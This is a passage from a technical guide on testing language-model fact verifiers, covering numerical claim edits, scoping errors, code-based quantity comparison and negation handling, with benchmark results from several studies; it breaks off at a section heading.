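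c × (1 − p) × S > p × R

On WiCE, S is 11.5 and R is 18.6. If half the packets are adequate, the checklist is worth using when a false support does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a false rejection. If 90% are adequate, a false support has to do almost 15 times as much harm. On EntailmentBank, the corresponding thresholds are 0.3 and 2.9. A team can put its own figures into the formula if it has measured both errors on its own packets.

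Simple step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect on three of the datasets. But on MuSiQue it reduced both error rates by three to four points, so the trade-off does not always occur.

Models that quote and list evidence do not always give a verdict that follows from it. Xu had models list the items for and against each claim before deciding. On the 150 claims with conflicting evidence, this reduced one-sided verdicts from 44 to 27 for GPT-5.6 Terra, from 45 to 33 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 72 to 58 for gpt-oss-120b. For Mistral Small 4, they rose from 32 to 37. In 18 of its 27 remaining one-sided verdicts, GPT-5.6 Terra had listed evidence against the verdict it gave. Xu adds that most of the strongest model's improvement came with more mistakes of the opposite kind, in which it called one-sided evidence conflicting.

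One response is to have a program compute the verdict from judgments about each part of a claim. Xu had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each claim and mark the evidence for every part, then applied a fixed rule to the marks. The rule got 39 of 100 plainly supported or refuted claims right, compared with 78 for the panel that judged each claim whole. It did not distinguish side details from the main point.

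When Xu used the marks only to block the panel's one-sided verdicts, such verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence fell from 28 to 15, but correct verdicts on the plain claims also fell, from 78 to 65. Because the check caused as many errors as it prevented, it would be more useful for choosing which claims a person should read than for changing verdicts automatically.

The missing-premise step can also cause errors, because a model asked to find a gap will usually report one. In preliminary experiments by Glockner and colleagues, language models reported faulty reasoning in 85% to 99% of claims that misrepresented a study, but also in 78% to 99% of true claims. Even when given the relevant passages, GPT-4 Turbo identified at least one of the annotated gaps in no more than half of the false claims, according to an imperfect automatic comparison. The prompt should therefore offer "none"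 as an answer, and a premise the model names should count against the claim only if the written standard excludes it.

When a verifier finds no words supporting part of a claim, searching the same document again can reduce false rejections without loosening the standard, as the recovered quotations for Claude Opus 5 suggest. But each new attempt gives the verifier another chance to accept a bad passage. If it wrongly accepts 5% of inadequate passages and its errors are independent, five attempts raise the chance of false support to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Limiting the number of attempts, then making one fresh judgement of all the quoted words together, would reduce that risk.

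## Numbers, units and quantities

Numbers need a closer check than most parts of a claim because a passage can match the claim almost word for word and differ only in a digit, a unit or a year. Such errors are common even in edited text. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorted the errors reported in 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and found 79 in a number, 121 in a word and 30 in a longer phrase. It also separated wrong values from numbers with too many or too few digits.

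The table below shows errors that a verifier should catch. The first two examples and the ones on rounding and ranges come from *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025). Those about House bills and Lagos come from *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning* (Smink, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The other three are invented.

| Error | Claim | Evidence | Problem |
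|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The cost was $330,000. | $300,000 | 10% too high |
| Wrong scale | Revenue was fifty million dollars. | 5,000,000 dollars | Ten times too high |
| Wrong unit | Her vitamin D level was 75 ng/mL. | 75 nmol/L | 75 nmol/L is about 30 ng/mL |
| Bad rounding | The bill was about 1,200 dollars. | 1,025 dollars | The bill rounds to 1,000 |
| Wrong range | Between 30 and 40 percent agreed. | 25 percent | The figure is outside the range |
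| Percent for percentage points | Unemployment rose by 1%. | It rose from 4% to 5% | The rise is one percentage point, or 25% |
| Wrong group | Only 16% of Democratic-sponsored bills were substantive. | Democrats sponsored 16% of the bills that the House passed | The 16% describes a different group of bills |
| Wrong date | Lagos raised 700 million naira a month in 1999. | 44.5 billion naira a month in 2021 | There is no figure for 1999 |
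| Wrong condition | The battery lasts 20 hours. | 20 hours with the screen off | The claim drops the condition |

The last three are scoping errors, in which a correct number is attached to the wrong group, date or condition. Checking with a calculator can reveal a wrong scale, but not that a figure belongs to another year.

Converting units can also depend on what was measured. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026) lists changed units among the causes of a model's mistakes in checking citations, and gives the example "75 nmol/liter". A program can convert that to nanograms per millilitre only if it is given the substance, because the conversion depends on molecular weight.

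### Changing the number in a claim

Aarnes and Setty tested whether verifiers notice such changes by editing claims from QuanTemp, a dataset of numerical claims from fact-checking sites. They used 260 true and 604 false claims, each with its evidence, and removed the summaries that gave away the fact-checker's verdict. They made six kinds of edit:

- Numeration: write the number in words instead of digits.
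- Approximation: round the number and add "about".
- Range: replace the number with a span around it, usually 10% either side.
- Random replacement: put in another number with as many digits.
- Negative number: add a minus sign to a percentage.
- Masking: replace every digit with "#".

The first three edits each have a label-preserving version, which keeps a true claim true, and a label-flipping version, which makes it false. To flip the label, the program raised the number by 10% before writing it in words, multiplied it by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5 before rounding, or chose a range that excluded it. The other three have only label-flipping versions. People checked the edited claims and removed invalid ones.

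The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on edited versions of true claims when the prompt included no examples. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) ran with its reasoning mode off.

| Edit | False versions | GPT-5 rejected | Gemini rejected | GPT-5 accepted true version | Gemini accepted true version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeration | 213 | 86.38 | 83.57 | 77.00 | 79.81 |
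| Approximation | 170 | 93.53 | 95.29 | 75.29 | 60.69 |
| Range | 188 | 92.02 | 93.09 | 73.40 | 43.92 |
| Random replacement | 213 | 89.20 | 96.71 | – | – |
| Negative number | 51 | 33.33 | 54.90 | – | – |
| Masking | 213 | 19.72 | 25.82 | – | – |

Gemini rejected more than half of the true claims restated as ranges, although it scored very well on range edits that flipped the label. It had accepted 82.69% of the same kind of true claims before editing, so the new wording caused most of the rejections. GPT-5 accepted fewer claims before editing, 76.15%, but its acceptance rate fell by less than three percentage points.

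Averaging accuracy on true and false claims makes the comparison fairer. On ranges, GPT-5 averages 83%, Gemini 69%, and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini (2024) 77%. GPT-4o-mini caught fewer false ranges than Gemini but accepted 79.79% of the true ones.

Gemini's 43.92% also depends on the setup. With its reasoning mode on, it accepted 61.70% of the true ranges. Aarnes and Setty's follow-up study, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), reports 74.33% for the same model on 190 similar items. That score excludes replies that a program could not parse, which were about 16% of Gemini's replies to label-preserving claims. Counting those as errors would lower the score to roughly 62%. The 43.92% is therefore not a fixed property of Gemini, and a team has reason to test ranges with its own prompt.

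### Why verifiers miss the changes

In the first study, Aarnes and Setty read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 32B (2025) wrote before their verdicts. The models often treated a masked number as a blank, filled it in from the evidence and then accepted the claim. They read minus signs as misplaced hyphens. They also dismissed the difference between $330,000 and $300,000 as minor.

The minus-sign result is less alarming than it looks, because writers normally express a fall with a word such as "decrease". An editor who saw "earnings growth of -4%" beside a source that gave 4% might also suspect a typo. There were only 51 of these claims, so the 95% interval for GPT-5's score runs from about 22% to 47%.

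The $330,000 example raises the question of how much imprecision to tolerate. The test's rules count a number written in words as false if it is 10% too high, but count a range that extends 10% either side as true. They round approximate dates to the nearest decade, so "about 2010" counts as a true restatement of 2014. None of these rules is unreasonable, but the prompt did not tell the models about them. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be disagreements about rounding, which also make some benchmark labels ambiguous.

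In another published example, the claim is that more than 2 million jobs were created and that young people took more than 1 million of them. The evidence gives 2.5 million and 1.1 million. Aarnes and Setty say that the model should have rejected the claim, but both figures satisfy "more than" in the claim as printed. They may have printed the original wording instead of the edited one. Either way, the example shows why a checker has to record the comparator, the words that specify how the two numbers should relate.

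Adding one edited, false claim of each kind to the prompt raised Gemini's score on negative numbers from 54.90% to 74.51% and its acceptance of true ranges from 43.92% to 53.19%, while its acceptance of unedited true claims barely changed. With reasoning on, the score on negative numbers rose more, from 58.82% to 88.24%, but acceptance of unedited true claims fell from 71.54% to 63.08%. The examples had made that version more likely to reject numerical claims in general. Pairing each false example with a harmless rewording might prevent this, though Aarnes and Setty did not test that.

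### Testing the claim that a small model wins

The follow-up study, from October 2026, fine-tuned Qwen3 8B (2025) on a mix of original and edited QuanTemp claims. The tuned model got 97.67% of label-flipping edits right, compared with 73.96% for GPT-5.4 Pro (2026) and 8.65% for the same Qwen model tuned only on unedited claims.

| Label-flipping edit | Claims | GPT-5.4 Pro | Qwen3 8B, not tuned | Tuned on unedited claims | Tuned on both |
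|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeration | 216 | 86.06 | 69.59 | 7.41 | 96.30 |
| Approximation | 139 | 92.70 | 85.05 | 8.63 | 95.68 |
| Range | 190 | 93.44 | 82.35 | 9.47 | 95.79 |
| Random replacement | 216 | 90.14 | 86.98 | 12.50 | 99.54 |
| Negative number | 52 | 39.22 | 27.27 | 7.69 | 98.08 |
| Masking | 216 | 17.00 | 8.87 | 5.56 | 100.00 |
| Published average | | 73.96 | 62.80 | 8.65 | 97.67 |
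| Average without masking | 813 | 87.0 | 77.1 | 9.5 | 97.0 |

Masked claims account for much of the gap. A claim that the unemployment rate fell to "####" gives no figure to compare with the evidence, so "not enough information" fits it better than "false". The prompt allowed only true or false, and the benchmark scored "false" as correct. Leaving those claims out and weighting the other five scores by the number of claims gives GPT-5.4 Pro

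(139 × 0.9270 + 216 × 0.8606 + 190 × 0.9344 + 216 × 0.9014 + 52 × 0.3922) / 813 = 707.4 / 813 ≈ 87.0%

The fine-tuned model scores 97.0% on the same five edits, so its lead shrinks from 24 points to 10. GPT-5.4 Pro's score rises to 90.3% when the 52 negative numbers are also left out.

The same calculation over all six edits gives about 72.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro, not the published 73.96%. Part of the difference is that the scores left out unparseable replies. The published figure also appears to include the unedited claims. The whole numbers that best fit the percentages are 723 correct verdicts on 992 edited claims and 200 on 256 unedited ones, for a total of 923 out of 1,248, or 73.96%.

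Masked claims are still worth testing, because a verifier that accepts one has filled in the missing part of the claim and wrongly reported that the evidence supports it. They belong in a separate test that lets the verifier abstain.

The fine-tuned model still leads GPT-5.4 Pro on this dataset. It also accepted more of the label-preserving edits, 91.38% against 80.28%, so its lead does not come from rejecting everything. But it had trained on other QuanTemp claims with the same kinds of edit, while GPT-5.4 Pro received only an instruction. When Aarnes and Setty left one kind of edit out of training, the model's score on that edit fell to 62.04% for numeration, 67.31% for negative numbers and 13.43% for masking. When they left out approximations, the model still rejected the false ones but accepted only 53.96% of the true ones.

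The 8.65% result is a more useful warning for anyone who plans to fine-tune a verifier. That model accepted 95.83% of the unedited true claims and 95.78% of their harmless rewordings, so it would have looked excellent on an ordinary test set. But it also accepted more than nine in ten of the false versions, because it had learned to recognise something about a true claim or its evidence other than the number.

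No comparable scores appear to exist for models released in the second half of 2026.

### Changing the evidence instead

Aarnes and Setty argue that their fine-tuned model really compares quantities, because tuning helped most when the edited number was close to the original. Accuracy rose by 7.50 points (from 87.99% to 95.49%) when the edited number was within 10% of the original, but by only 2.91 points (from 96.69% to 99.60%) when it was more than 100% away.

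However, the untuned model had little room to improve on the larger changes. Tuning removed about 62% of its errors on the near misses and about 88% of those on the most obvious changes. The pattern therefore doesn't rule out that the model learned to notice odd-looking edits.

VitaminC is a more revealing test because it pairs a claim with a Wikipedia sentence before and after a real revision, so a number in the evidence changes while the claim keeps its natural wording. Aarnes and Setty selected 5,227 pairs in which one version supports the claim and the other refutes it, and counted a pair as correct only if the verifier judged both versions correctly.

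The untuned Qwen3 8B got 84.25% of the pairs right. After tuning on edited QuanTemp claims, it got only 54.45% right and accepted the refuting sentence in 31.5% of pairs, up from 8.4%. For example, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million. It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were close, which was enough for the edited claims but not for claims that set a limit.

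Training on both datasets solved the problem within these tests, with the model getting 97.15% of the VitaminC pairs right and scoring 98.20% on QuanTemp. A team that fine-tunes a verifier should therefore change numbers in both the claims and the evidence, and include limits such as "more than" and "at least". Aarnes and Setty say unit conversion, date arithmetic, compound quantities and numbers in tables remain untested.

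### The right number in the wrong place

Both studies give the verifier a number that is wrong for the claim. In a scoping error, the number may be right, so checking whether it appears in the evidence won't reveal the error. Smink looked for scoping errors in the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and describes three ways they arise.

The model may copy a number correctly but misread what it measures. For example, one claim was that an estimated 50% of households would see lower water bills, but the model looked for evidence that bills would fall by 50%.

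A verifier may also combine numbers that don't belong together. Another claim was that US police had shot and killed nearly 1,000 people between April 2020 and April 2021. According to the evidence, there were 1,021 deaths in 2020, and in 2021 police shot and killed about 16 times as many civilians as the 73 officers who were gunned down. The model multiplied 73 by 16, added the result to 1,021 and got 2,189. The arithmetic is correct, but the total covers two calendar years instead of the roughly one year in the claim.

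Finally, the model may rely on prior knowledge of a number. It rejected a claim that Congress had 278 Republicans because it recalled a figure of 254. The claim gave no date, which made the problem worse, and the model did not check which Congress it was about.

A human annotator found scoping errors in 17 of 38 fact-checking traces (44.7%) and 11 of 41 question-answering traces (26.8%). The annotator judged that the error contributed to a wrong answer in six of the 17 fact-checking cases (35.3%) and nine of the 11 question-answering cases (81.8%). Scoping errors therefore contributed to a wrong verdict in about one in six of all the fact-checking traces. The samples are small and the model is weak by 2026 standards, so these rates may not apply to a newer verifier. A verdict can still be correct when the trace contains a scoping error, since the error did not contribute to a wrong answer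 in the other 11 fact-checking cases.

Smink also built an automatic detector, which extracts every number from the reasoning and looks for a match in the claim or evidence. Qwen2.5 14B (2024) then judges whether each number kept its meaning and weights it by its importance to the answer. The detector flags the reasoning if any number above a set weight is misused. Its agreement with the human annotator was moderate.

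The weights add up to one, so if the reasoning contains four equally important numbers, each gets 0.25, but if it contains 20, each gets 0.05. With a fixed threshold, the detector could miss a serious error because the reasoning contains many numbers. A verifier would be safer checking every quantity that the claim asserts, without weights.

### Comparing quantities in code

A language model is useful for working out what a number refers to, while ordinary code is better at converting and comparing it. One procedure divides the work as follows:

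1. The model extracts five fields for each quantity in the claim: value, unit, referent, date and comparator. The referent is what the number measures, including any group or condition.
2. It extracts the same fields from the evidence and copies the words they came from. A program confirms that those words are in the packet.
3. The model compares the referents and dates. If they don't match, the passage can't settle that part of the claim, however similar the numbers are.
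4. A program converts both values to the same unit. It treats percent and percentage points as different units.
5. The program compares the values under a written tolerance rule.

A simple tolerance rule treats each number as a range. Let E be the values the evidence allows and C the values that would make the claim true. The quantity is supported if all of E lies inside C, and refuted if E and C don't overlap. If only part of E lies inside C, the evidence isn't precise enough, and the verdict is "not enough information".

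A plain number can be treated as a range that extends half a unit of its last stated digit in each direction, so 3.5 covers 3.45 to 3.55. "About" can allow a margin of 5%, or whatever suits the subject. A stated range keeps its own limits. "More than $25 million" starts just above $25 million and gets no tolerance, so evidence of $24.9 million refutes it. If the evidence gives "$25 million" and may have been rounded to the nearest million, the result is "not enough information", because the true figure could be above or below $25 million.

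A verifier needs a rule, set in advance, for whether to read round numbers as exact. If "$300,000" is exact, it refutes a claim of $330,000. If it was rounded to the nearest hundred thousand, it could mean anything from $250,000 to $350,000 and doesn't settle the claim. Reading round numbers as exact unless the passage says "about" or "nearly" is a workable default for money and official counts, but a poor one for crowd sizes.

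The Lagos claim shows how the procedure works:

| Field | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 700 million | 267 billion |
| Unit | Naira per month | Naira per six months |
| Referent | Revenue generated by Lagos | Revenue generated by Lagos |
| Date | 1999 | January to June 2021 |
| Comparator | Equal to | Equal to |

The dates differ, so the verdict is "not enough information" and the program doesn't need to compare the values. The model that Smink studied used the 2021 figure anyway. It divided 267 billion by six correctly, then wrote that the result, 44.5 billion, was "significantly lower" than 700 million, when it is about 64 times as high. Comparing the two numbers in code would have avoided this mistake.

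Changing the claim shows how the tolerance rule applies. The monthly average also appears directly in the evidence as 44.5 billion naira, so E ranges from 44.45 to 44.55 billion.

| Claim about the first half of 2021 | Values that make it true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lagos raised about 45 billion naira a month. | 42.75 to 47.25 billion a month | Supported |
| Lagos raised more than 45 billion naira a month. | Above 45 billion a month | Refuted |
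| Lagos raised between 40 and 50 billion naira a month. | 40 to 50 billion a month | Supported |
| Lagos raised 44.5 million naira a month. | 44.45 to 44.55 million a month | Refuted: wrong scale |
| Lagos raised 44.5 billion naira in total. | About 7.4 billion a month | Refuted: a monthly figure given as the total |

Checking some claims requires a number that the retrieved evidence doesn't contain. In one case from *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, the source gave only the infection rate in the UK. The annotators treated the UK's population as known and marked the citation as contradicted, while the model abstained because the source didn't state it. The model was right under a strict standard of support. Under a permissive standard, the program could take the population from an approved table for the right year and record that it did.

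The main risk is that the model extracts a field incorrectly. If it labels the 2021 revenue as a figure for 1999, the code will compare the numbers correctly but return a wrong verdict. The extracted fields make that mistake visible, so a person can check a sample against the passages and count how often each field is wrong.

No published experiment appears to measure the whole procedure, and results for parts of it are mixed. Smink used the scoping detector to help choose among 12 reasoning traces for each fact-check and 20 for each financial question, and found only modest improvements in the final answers. Aarnes and Setty told their fine-tuned model to extract, convert and compare the quantities step by step, and its score on the VitaminC pairs fell from 54.45% to 46.15%. However, the model returned only a verdict, as it was trained to do, and never wrote out the steps, so the result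 is little evidence of how a system that does carry them out would perform.

A prompt that explained how to treat limits raised the same score to 69.16%, well below the untuned model's 84.25%. Code should be more reliable for that comparison and for simple arithmetic. The verifier in Pavlíček and colleagues' study, for example, failed to calculate a percentage from two counts. A team can measure the benefit by running its verifier with and without the code on pairs of claims that differ in one quantity. The pairs should include slightly wrong numbers, changed units and correct numbers with the wrong date, and a pair should earn credit only when both verdicts are right.

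## Negation and opposite meanings

A single word can reverse a claim's meaning. "The board approved the merger" and "The board did not approve the merger" can't both be true, but they share most of their words, so a verifier that relies on overlap will treat them as a close match. A minus sign in front of a percentage causes the same problem. Negation is also common, and Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, cite an estimate that about a quarter of English sentences contain a negation.

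The evidence can contain a negation as well as the claim, which gives four combinations:

| | Evidence: The board approved the merger. | Evidence: The board did not approve the merger. |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: The board approved the merger. | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: The board did not approve the merger. | Refuted | Supported |

A "not" in the claim therefore says nothing about the verdict until the verifier has read the evidence. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, write the rule as a product:

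r = m × p(evidence) × p(claim)

The polarity p is +1 for a sentence that affirms an event and −1 for one that denies it. The match m is 1 if the claim and the evidence describe the same event and 0 if they don't. Multiplying m by the two polarities gives r, and the verdict is "supported" when r is +1, "refuted" when it is −1 and "not enough information" when it is 0. If the claim is about a merger and the evidence is that the board did not approve a share sale, m is 0, so the verdict is "not enough information" despite the negation.

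When a claim is negative, a verifier can also mistake missing evidence for support. For example, retrieved evidence that never mentions a vote on a merger does not establish that the board failed to approve the merger. Saeed and Razniewski's prompt forbids the verifier to treat missing evidence as refutation, but its examples include no negative claims. A verifier that will judge negative claims also needs an example showing that missing evidence does not count as support.

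### Forms of negation

Many negations don't use the word "not", and some sentences with "not" rule out less than they seem to. The examples below are invented, and their verdicts follow the strict standard of support.

| Form | Evidence | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Un-" | The staff were not happy. | The staff were unhappy. | Not enough information: they may have been indifferent |
| "Failed to" | The board failed to approve the merger. | The board did not approve the merger. | Supported |
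| "No longer" | Lee no longer runs the company. | Lee has never run the company. | Refuted: Lee once did |
| "Only" | The board approved only the merger. | The board approved the share sale. | Refuted: "only" rules out everything else |
| "Few" | Few shareholders backed the merger. | Most shareholders backed the merger. | Refuted |
| "No" with a noun | No director backed the merger. Lee is a director. | Lee backed the merger. | Refuted |
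| Double negation | The merger was not illegal. | The merger was legal. | Supported |
| Scope | The board did not reject the merger because of its price. | The board rejected the merger. | Not enough information: it may have had another reason, or not rejected it at all |

A negative prefix doesn't always mean the same as "not". "Invalid" means "not valid", but "unhappy" is stronger than "not happy". The sentence in the last row is ambiguous because "not" may apply to the rejection or only to the reason for it.

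A keyword list won't catch all negations. CondaQA, a question-answering dataset on negation that Rezaei and Blanco use, has more than 200 different cues, including "refuse", "absence", "a lack of" and "instead of".

### Hallucination detection on negated text

*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025) reports the experiment closest to verification. The researchers used three datasets in which a model must say whether a text is faithful or contains a hallucination, meaning something that the source or the facts contradict. GPT-4o added "not" once to each text so that faithful texts became hallucinations and vice versa. Three runs of GPT-4o then checked every new text and label. The researchers kept the 1,950 of 6,257 items that passed every check, read them all and corrected 27.

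The table gives accuracy before and after negation on HaluEval, the largest of the three datasets. The last two columns cover only the negated texts, 600 of them faithful and 600 hallucinated.

| Model | Answers | Dialogue | Summaries | Faithful texts accepted | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 48.25 → 49.50 | 61.50 → 49.75 | 47.50 → 46.25 | 13.0% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 76.50 → 55.25 | 78.25 → 45.00 | 66.00 → 51.75 | 31.0% | 70.3% |
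| Mistral 7B (2024) | 59.00 → 52.00 | 70.50 → 51.00 | 59.50 → 51.25 | 6.5% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3 4B (2025) | 44.25 → 27.75 | 74.25 → 51.50 | 56.25 → 46.75 | 6.2% | 77.8% |

Mistral called nearly all the negated texts hallucinations; calling every text a hallucination would score 50%. Most of the errors were false rejections. All four models also did worse on negated text in the other two datasets.

Seo, Moon and Lim report that correct "faithful" verdicts on HaluEval fell by 74.8% after negation. The size of that fall is doubtful because their counts before negation don't match the accuracies they report elsewhere. The table uses their counts after negation, which do match those accuracies.

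Some of the rejections may also have been correct, because negating an unsupported text produces a supported one only if the source contradicts the original. For example, a source that says only that the board met in March doesn't support the statement that the board approved the merger or the statement that it did not. The instructions to GPT-4o required the new text to fit real-world facts, which is a looser condition. Nobody has counted how many items this affects.

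In another test, the researchers replaced 5% of the negations with indirect ones such as "hardly" and another 5% with prefixes and suffixes. Some scores rose and others fell, but Qwen3's three scores did not change. That would be surprising if a tenth of the items had really changed, so this test provides little evidence about other forms of negation. All four models are small, and none is from 2026.

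### Missing the negation or reporting the wrong label

A model may give the wrong verdict on a negated claim because it processes the sentence as if the "not" were absent, or because it detects the "not" but still returns the wrong label.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested whether six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Mistral 7B (2023), respond to a negation and whether they then prefer the right answer. They used 648 pairs of unfinished sentences that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", and measured how strongly each model preferred one answer to another. Adding the negation shifted this preference in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs. But the models still preferred the wrong answer for about half of the negated sentences, and could complete the example with "bird". Without the negation,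 they preferred the right answer in 92% to 97% of cases.

The researchers then switched off attention, the mechanism that carries information from one word to another, in the later layers of each model. Accuracy on the negated sentences rose in all six models, from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. Something in the later layers had been shifting the models back to the familiar answer. The gains are probably overstated, because Zhou and colleagues report the best starting layer for each model on the same sentences. About a third of the answers were still wrong.

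Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found a similar failure in newer models. They took questions a model had answered correctly and negated them, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) repeated its original answer in 52.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) in 39.7%. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

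In Gemma 3 12B (2025), the negation had an effect even when the model failed, but the effect was too weak to change a high-confidence answer. In one component that helps to retrieve the original answer, attention to the relevant words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% in successful cases and from 38.1% to 17.2% in failures. When the researchers doubled the effect of the negation on selected neurons, the model still gave the original answer in 58.6% of the failed cases, down from 100%.

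These questions are odd, though, and a model may reasonably treat the "not" in "What is not the capital of Spain?" as a typing error. A verifier also has an easier task, since it doesn't have to name another city. The result matters most for claims about which the verifier has strong prior knowledge, because a remembered fact may likewise interfere with how it interprets the "not".

Doan and colleagues tested a task closer to a support judgement. They gave models one statement and one claim, each with or without "did not", and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or could not be determined. Qwen3 8B (2025) was nearly perfect on all four combinations. Phi-4 Mini (2025) did worse when a negation appeared, scoring 90.5% when a negative statement was paired with a positive claim.

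They then copied a small part of the model's internal state from one prompt into another. When the two prompts differed in whether claim and statement agreed in polarity, copying this part reversed the answer in more than 99% of cases. The researchers had located the part using only "did not", but copying it worked almost as well for "never" and "failed to". Both models therefore hold information about agreement that doesn't depend on the wording. This information could be a comparison of polarities or just the decision "true" or "false", and Doan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show which.

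Performance fell on natural sentences from MNLI, where Qwen3 8B got 80.2% of single verdicts right and Phi-4 Mini 54.8%. Negation may not be the main obstacle there, because a verifier can handle "not" correctly and still misjudge whether two sentences are about the same thing. Copying the "same event" signal into an undecided case produced a decision only about 65% of the time, and four of the seven open models the team first screened scored below 60% when the statement and claim described different events.

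Seo, Moon and Lim also looked inside the models but reached a different conclusion. The probability of the first output word developed in much the same way with and without the negation, which they took to mean that the models had failed to recognise it. But a model can be as confident in a wrong answer as in a right one. Zhou and colleagues' comparison between two competing answers is the more direct measure.

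On balance, the evidence from open models favours the second cause, that they process the negation but then give the wrong label. The Labor Day reply that Pavlíček and colleagues recorded fits this explanation, since its verdict contradicted its reasoning. For closed models, the only evidence is their behaviour, which is mixed. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) got every item right in *Not What You Meant* (2026), a set of synthetic reasoning problems in which the answer depends on how negation is defined. So Claude Sonnet 5 can evidently process a negation, but whether it does depends on the task. No test of support judgements with matched positive and negative claims appears to exist for models released in the second half of 2026.

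### Negation in the question

A verifier's instructions can also contain a negation. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short premises, such as that someone must be at a party, and asked about a conclusion in several ways. The table compares "Is it incorrect that" and "Is it invalid to conclude that" with "Is it not correct that" and "Is it not valid to conclude that", which have the same correct answers.

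| Model (2026) | Accuracy with "in-" | Accuracy with "not" | "Yes" answers with "in-" | "Yes" answers with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |

An accuracy of 17.5% on yes-or-no questions is far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably read "Is it not correct that" as a request for agreement, as many people would, and said "yes" because the conclusion did follow. Hasan and colleagues recognise this ambiguity. They also turned reasoning off or down where they could, so the same models may do better in normal use.

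The remedy takes no extra effort. It is to ask "Does the evidence establish the claim?" and have the verifier return a named verdict instead of "yes" or "no". Named verdicts also avoid a model's preference for one of those words. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50% on both "yes" and "no" answers.

### How FEVER rewarded a shortcut

The tendency to reject negated claims goes back to fact-checking data. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, to label FEVER claims without showing it any evidence. It labeled 61.7% correctly, compared with 33.3% for random guessing among the three labels. NSMN, a leading system that used the evidence, scored only about eight points higher.

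Much of the explanation lay in a few phrases. The table gives the share of claims containing each phrase that had the label "refuted".

| Phrase in the claim | Training claims | Development claims |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| unable to | 88% | 95% |

FEVER's annotators often wrote false claims by negating true ones. As a result, a classifier that answered "refuted" whenever a claim contained "failed to" would be right 96% of the time on the development set. Remembered facts seem to have mattered less, since the accuracy of another classifier that saw only the claims fell just from 57.3% to 54.1% when Schuster and colleagues replaced its pretrained word representations with random ones.

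A shortcut like this raises a verifier's score on claims it can't judge. Suppose it judges 60% of claims correctly from the evidence and guesses the rest from their wording, with BERT's 61.7% success rate. Its accuracy would be 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.617, or about 85%.

To prevent models from predicting the label from a claim's wording alone, Schuster and colleagues took 239 claim-evidence pairs and wrote a second claim and second piece of evidence for each, stating the opposite facts. For example, they matched "Tim Roth is an English actor" with "Tim Roth is an American actor" and wrote evidence for the new claim. Each claim then appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. On claims labelled "supported" or "refuted", NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8% on ordinary FEVER data to 58.7% on the new pairs, and the accuracy of BERT with evidence fell from 86.2% to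 58.3%.

Even so, NSMN made some use of the evidence. It had judged every original pair correctly, so if it had used only the claims, it would have gotten exactly one of the three new pairs in each group right, or 33%.

Current verifiers usually aren't trained on FEVER alone, but its labels still favour any model that tends to reject negated claims. Answers that reflect the bias Seo, Moon and Lim observed would be marked wrong in their test but often correct in FEVER.

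### Testing with polarity pairs

A better test judges a claim and its negation against the same evidence and gives credit only if both verdicts are right. Half of the pairs need evidence that contains a negation. If none had it, a verifier could score 100% by refuting every negated claim and supporting every other one. The table shows how verifiers that follow simple rules would score if the four combinations of negated or non-negated claim and evidence were equally common.

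| Habit | Single verdicts | Pairs with positive evidence | Pairs with negative evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "supported" | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer "refuted" if the claim has a negation, otherwise "supported" | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Answer "refuted" if either text has a negation, otherwise "supported" | 75% | 100% | 0% |

A stricter score gives credit only when all four verdicts in a set are right, so each of these habits scores zero. On the 155 complete sets that Doan and colleagues took from MNLI, Qwen3 8B got 80.2% of single verdicts right but only 54.8% of sets, and Phi-4 Mini got 54.8% of single verdicts right but only 18.1% of sets.

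The two claims must be exact opposites, so that one is true whenever the other is false. The opposite of "All the directors approved" is "Not all the directors approved". "No director approved" is not an exact opposite, because both it and the original are false if half of them approved.

Simple rules can generate many of the pairs. Rezaei and Blanco used rules that add or remove "not", "n't" or "never", adjust the verb and replace words such as "already" with "yet". They checked 100 results by hand, and 96 were correct. GPT-4 and Llama 2 did worse because they kept changing other words to preserve the meaning. People have to write the pairs for "only", "few", "no longer" and the scope of a negation by hand. The set should also include evidence packets that don't mention the event, for which both verdicts must be "not enough information".

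### Measured remedies

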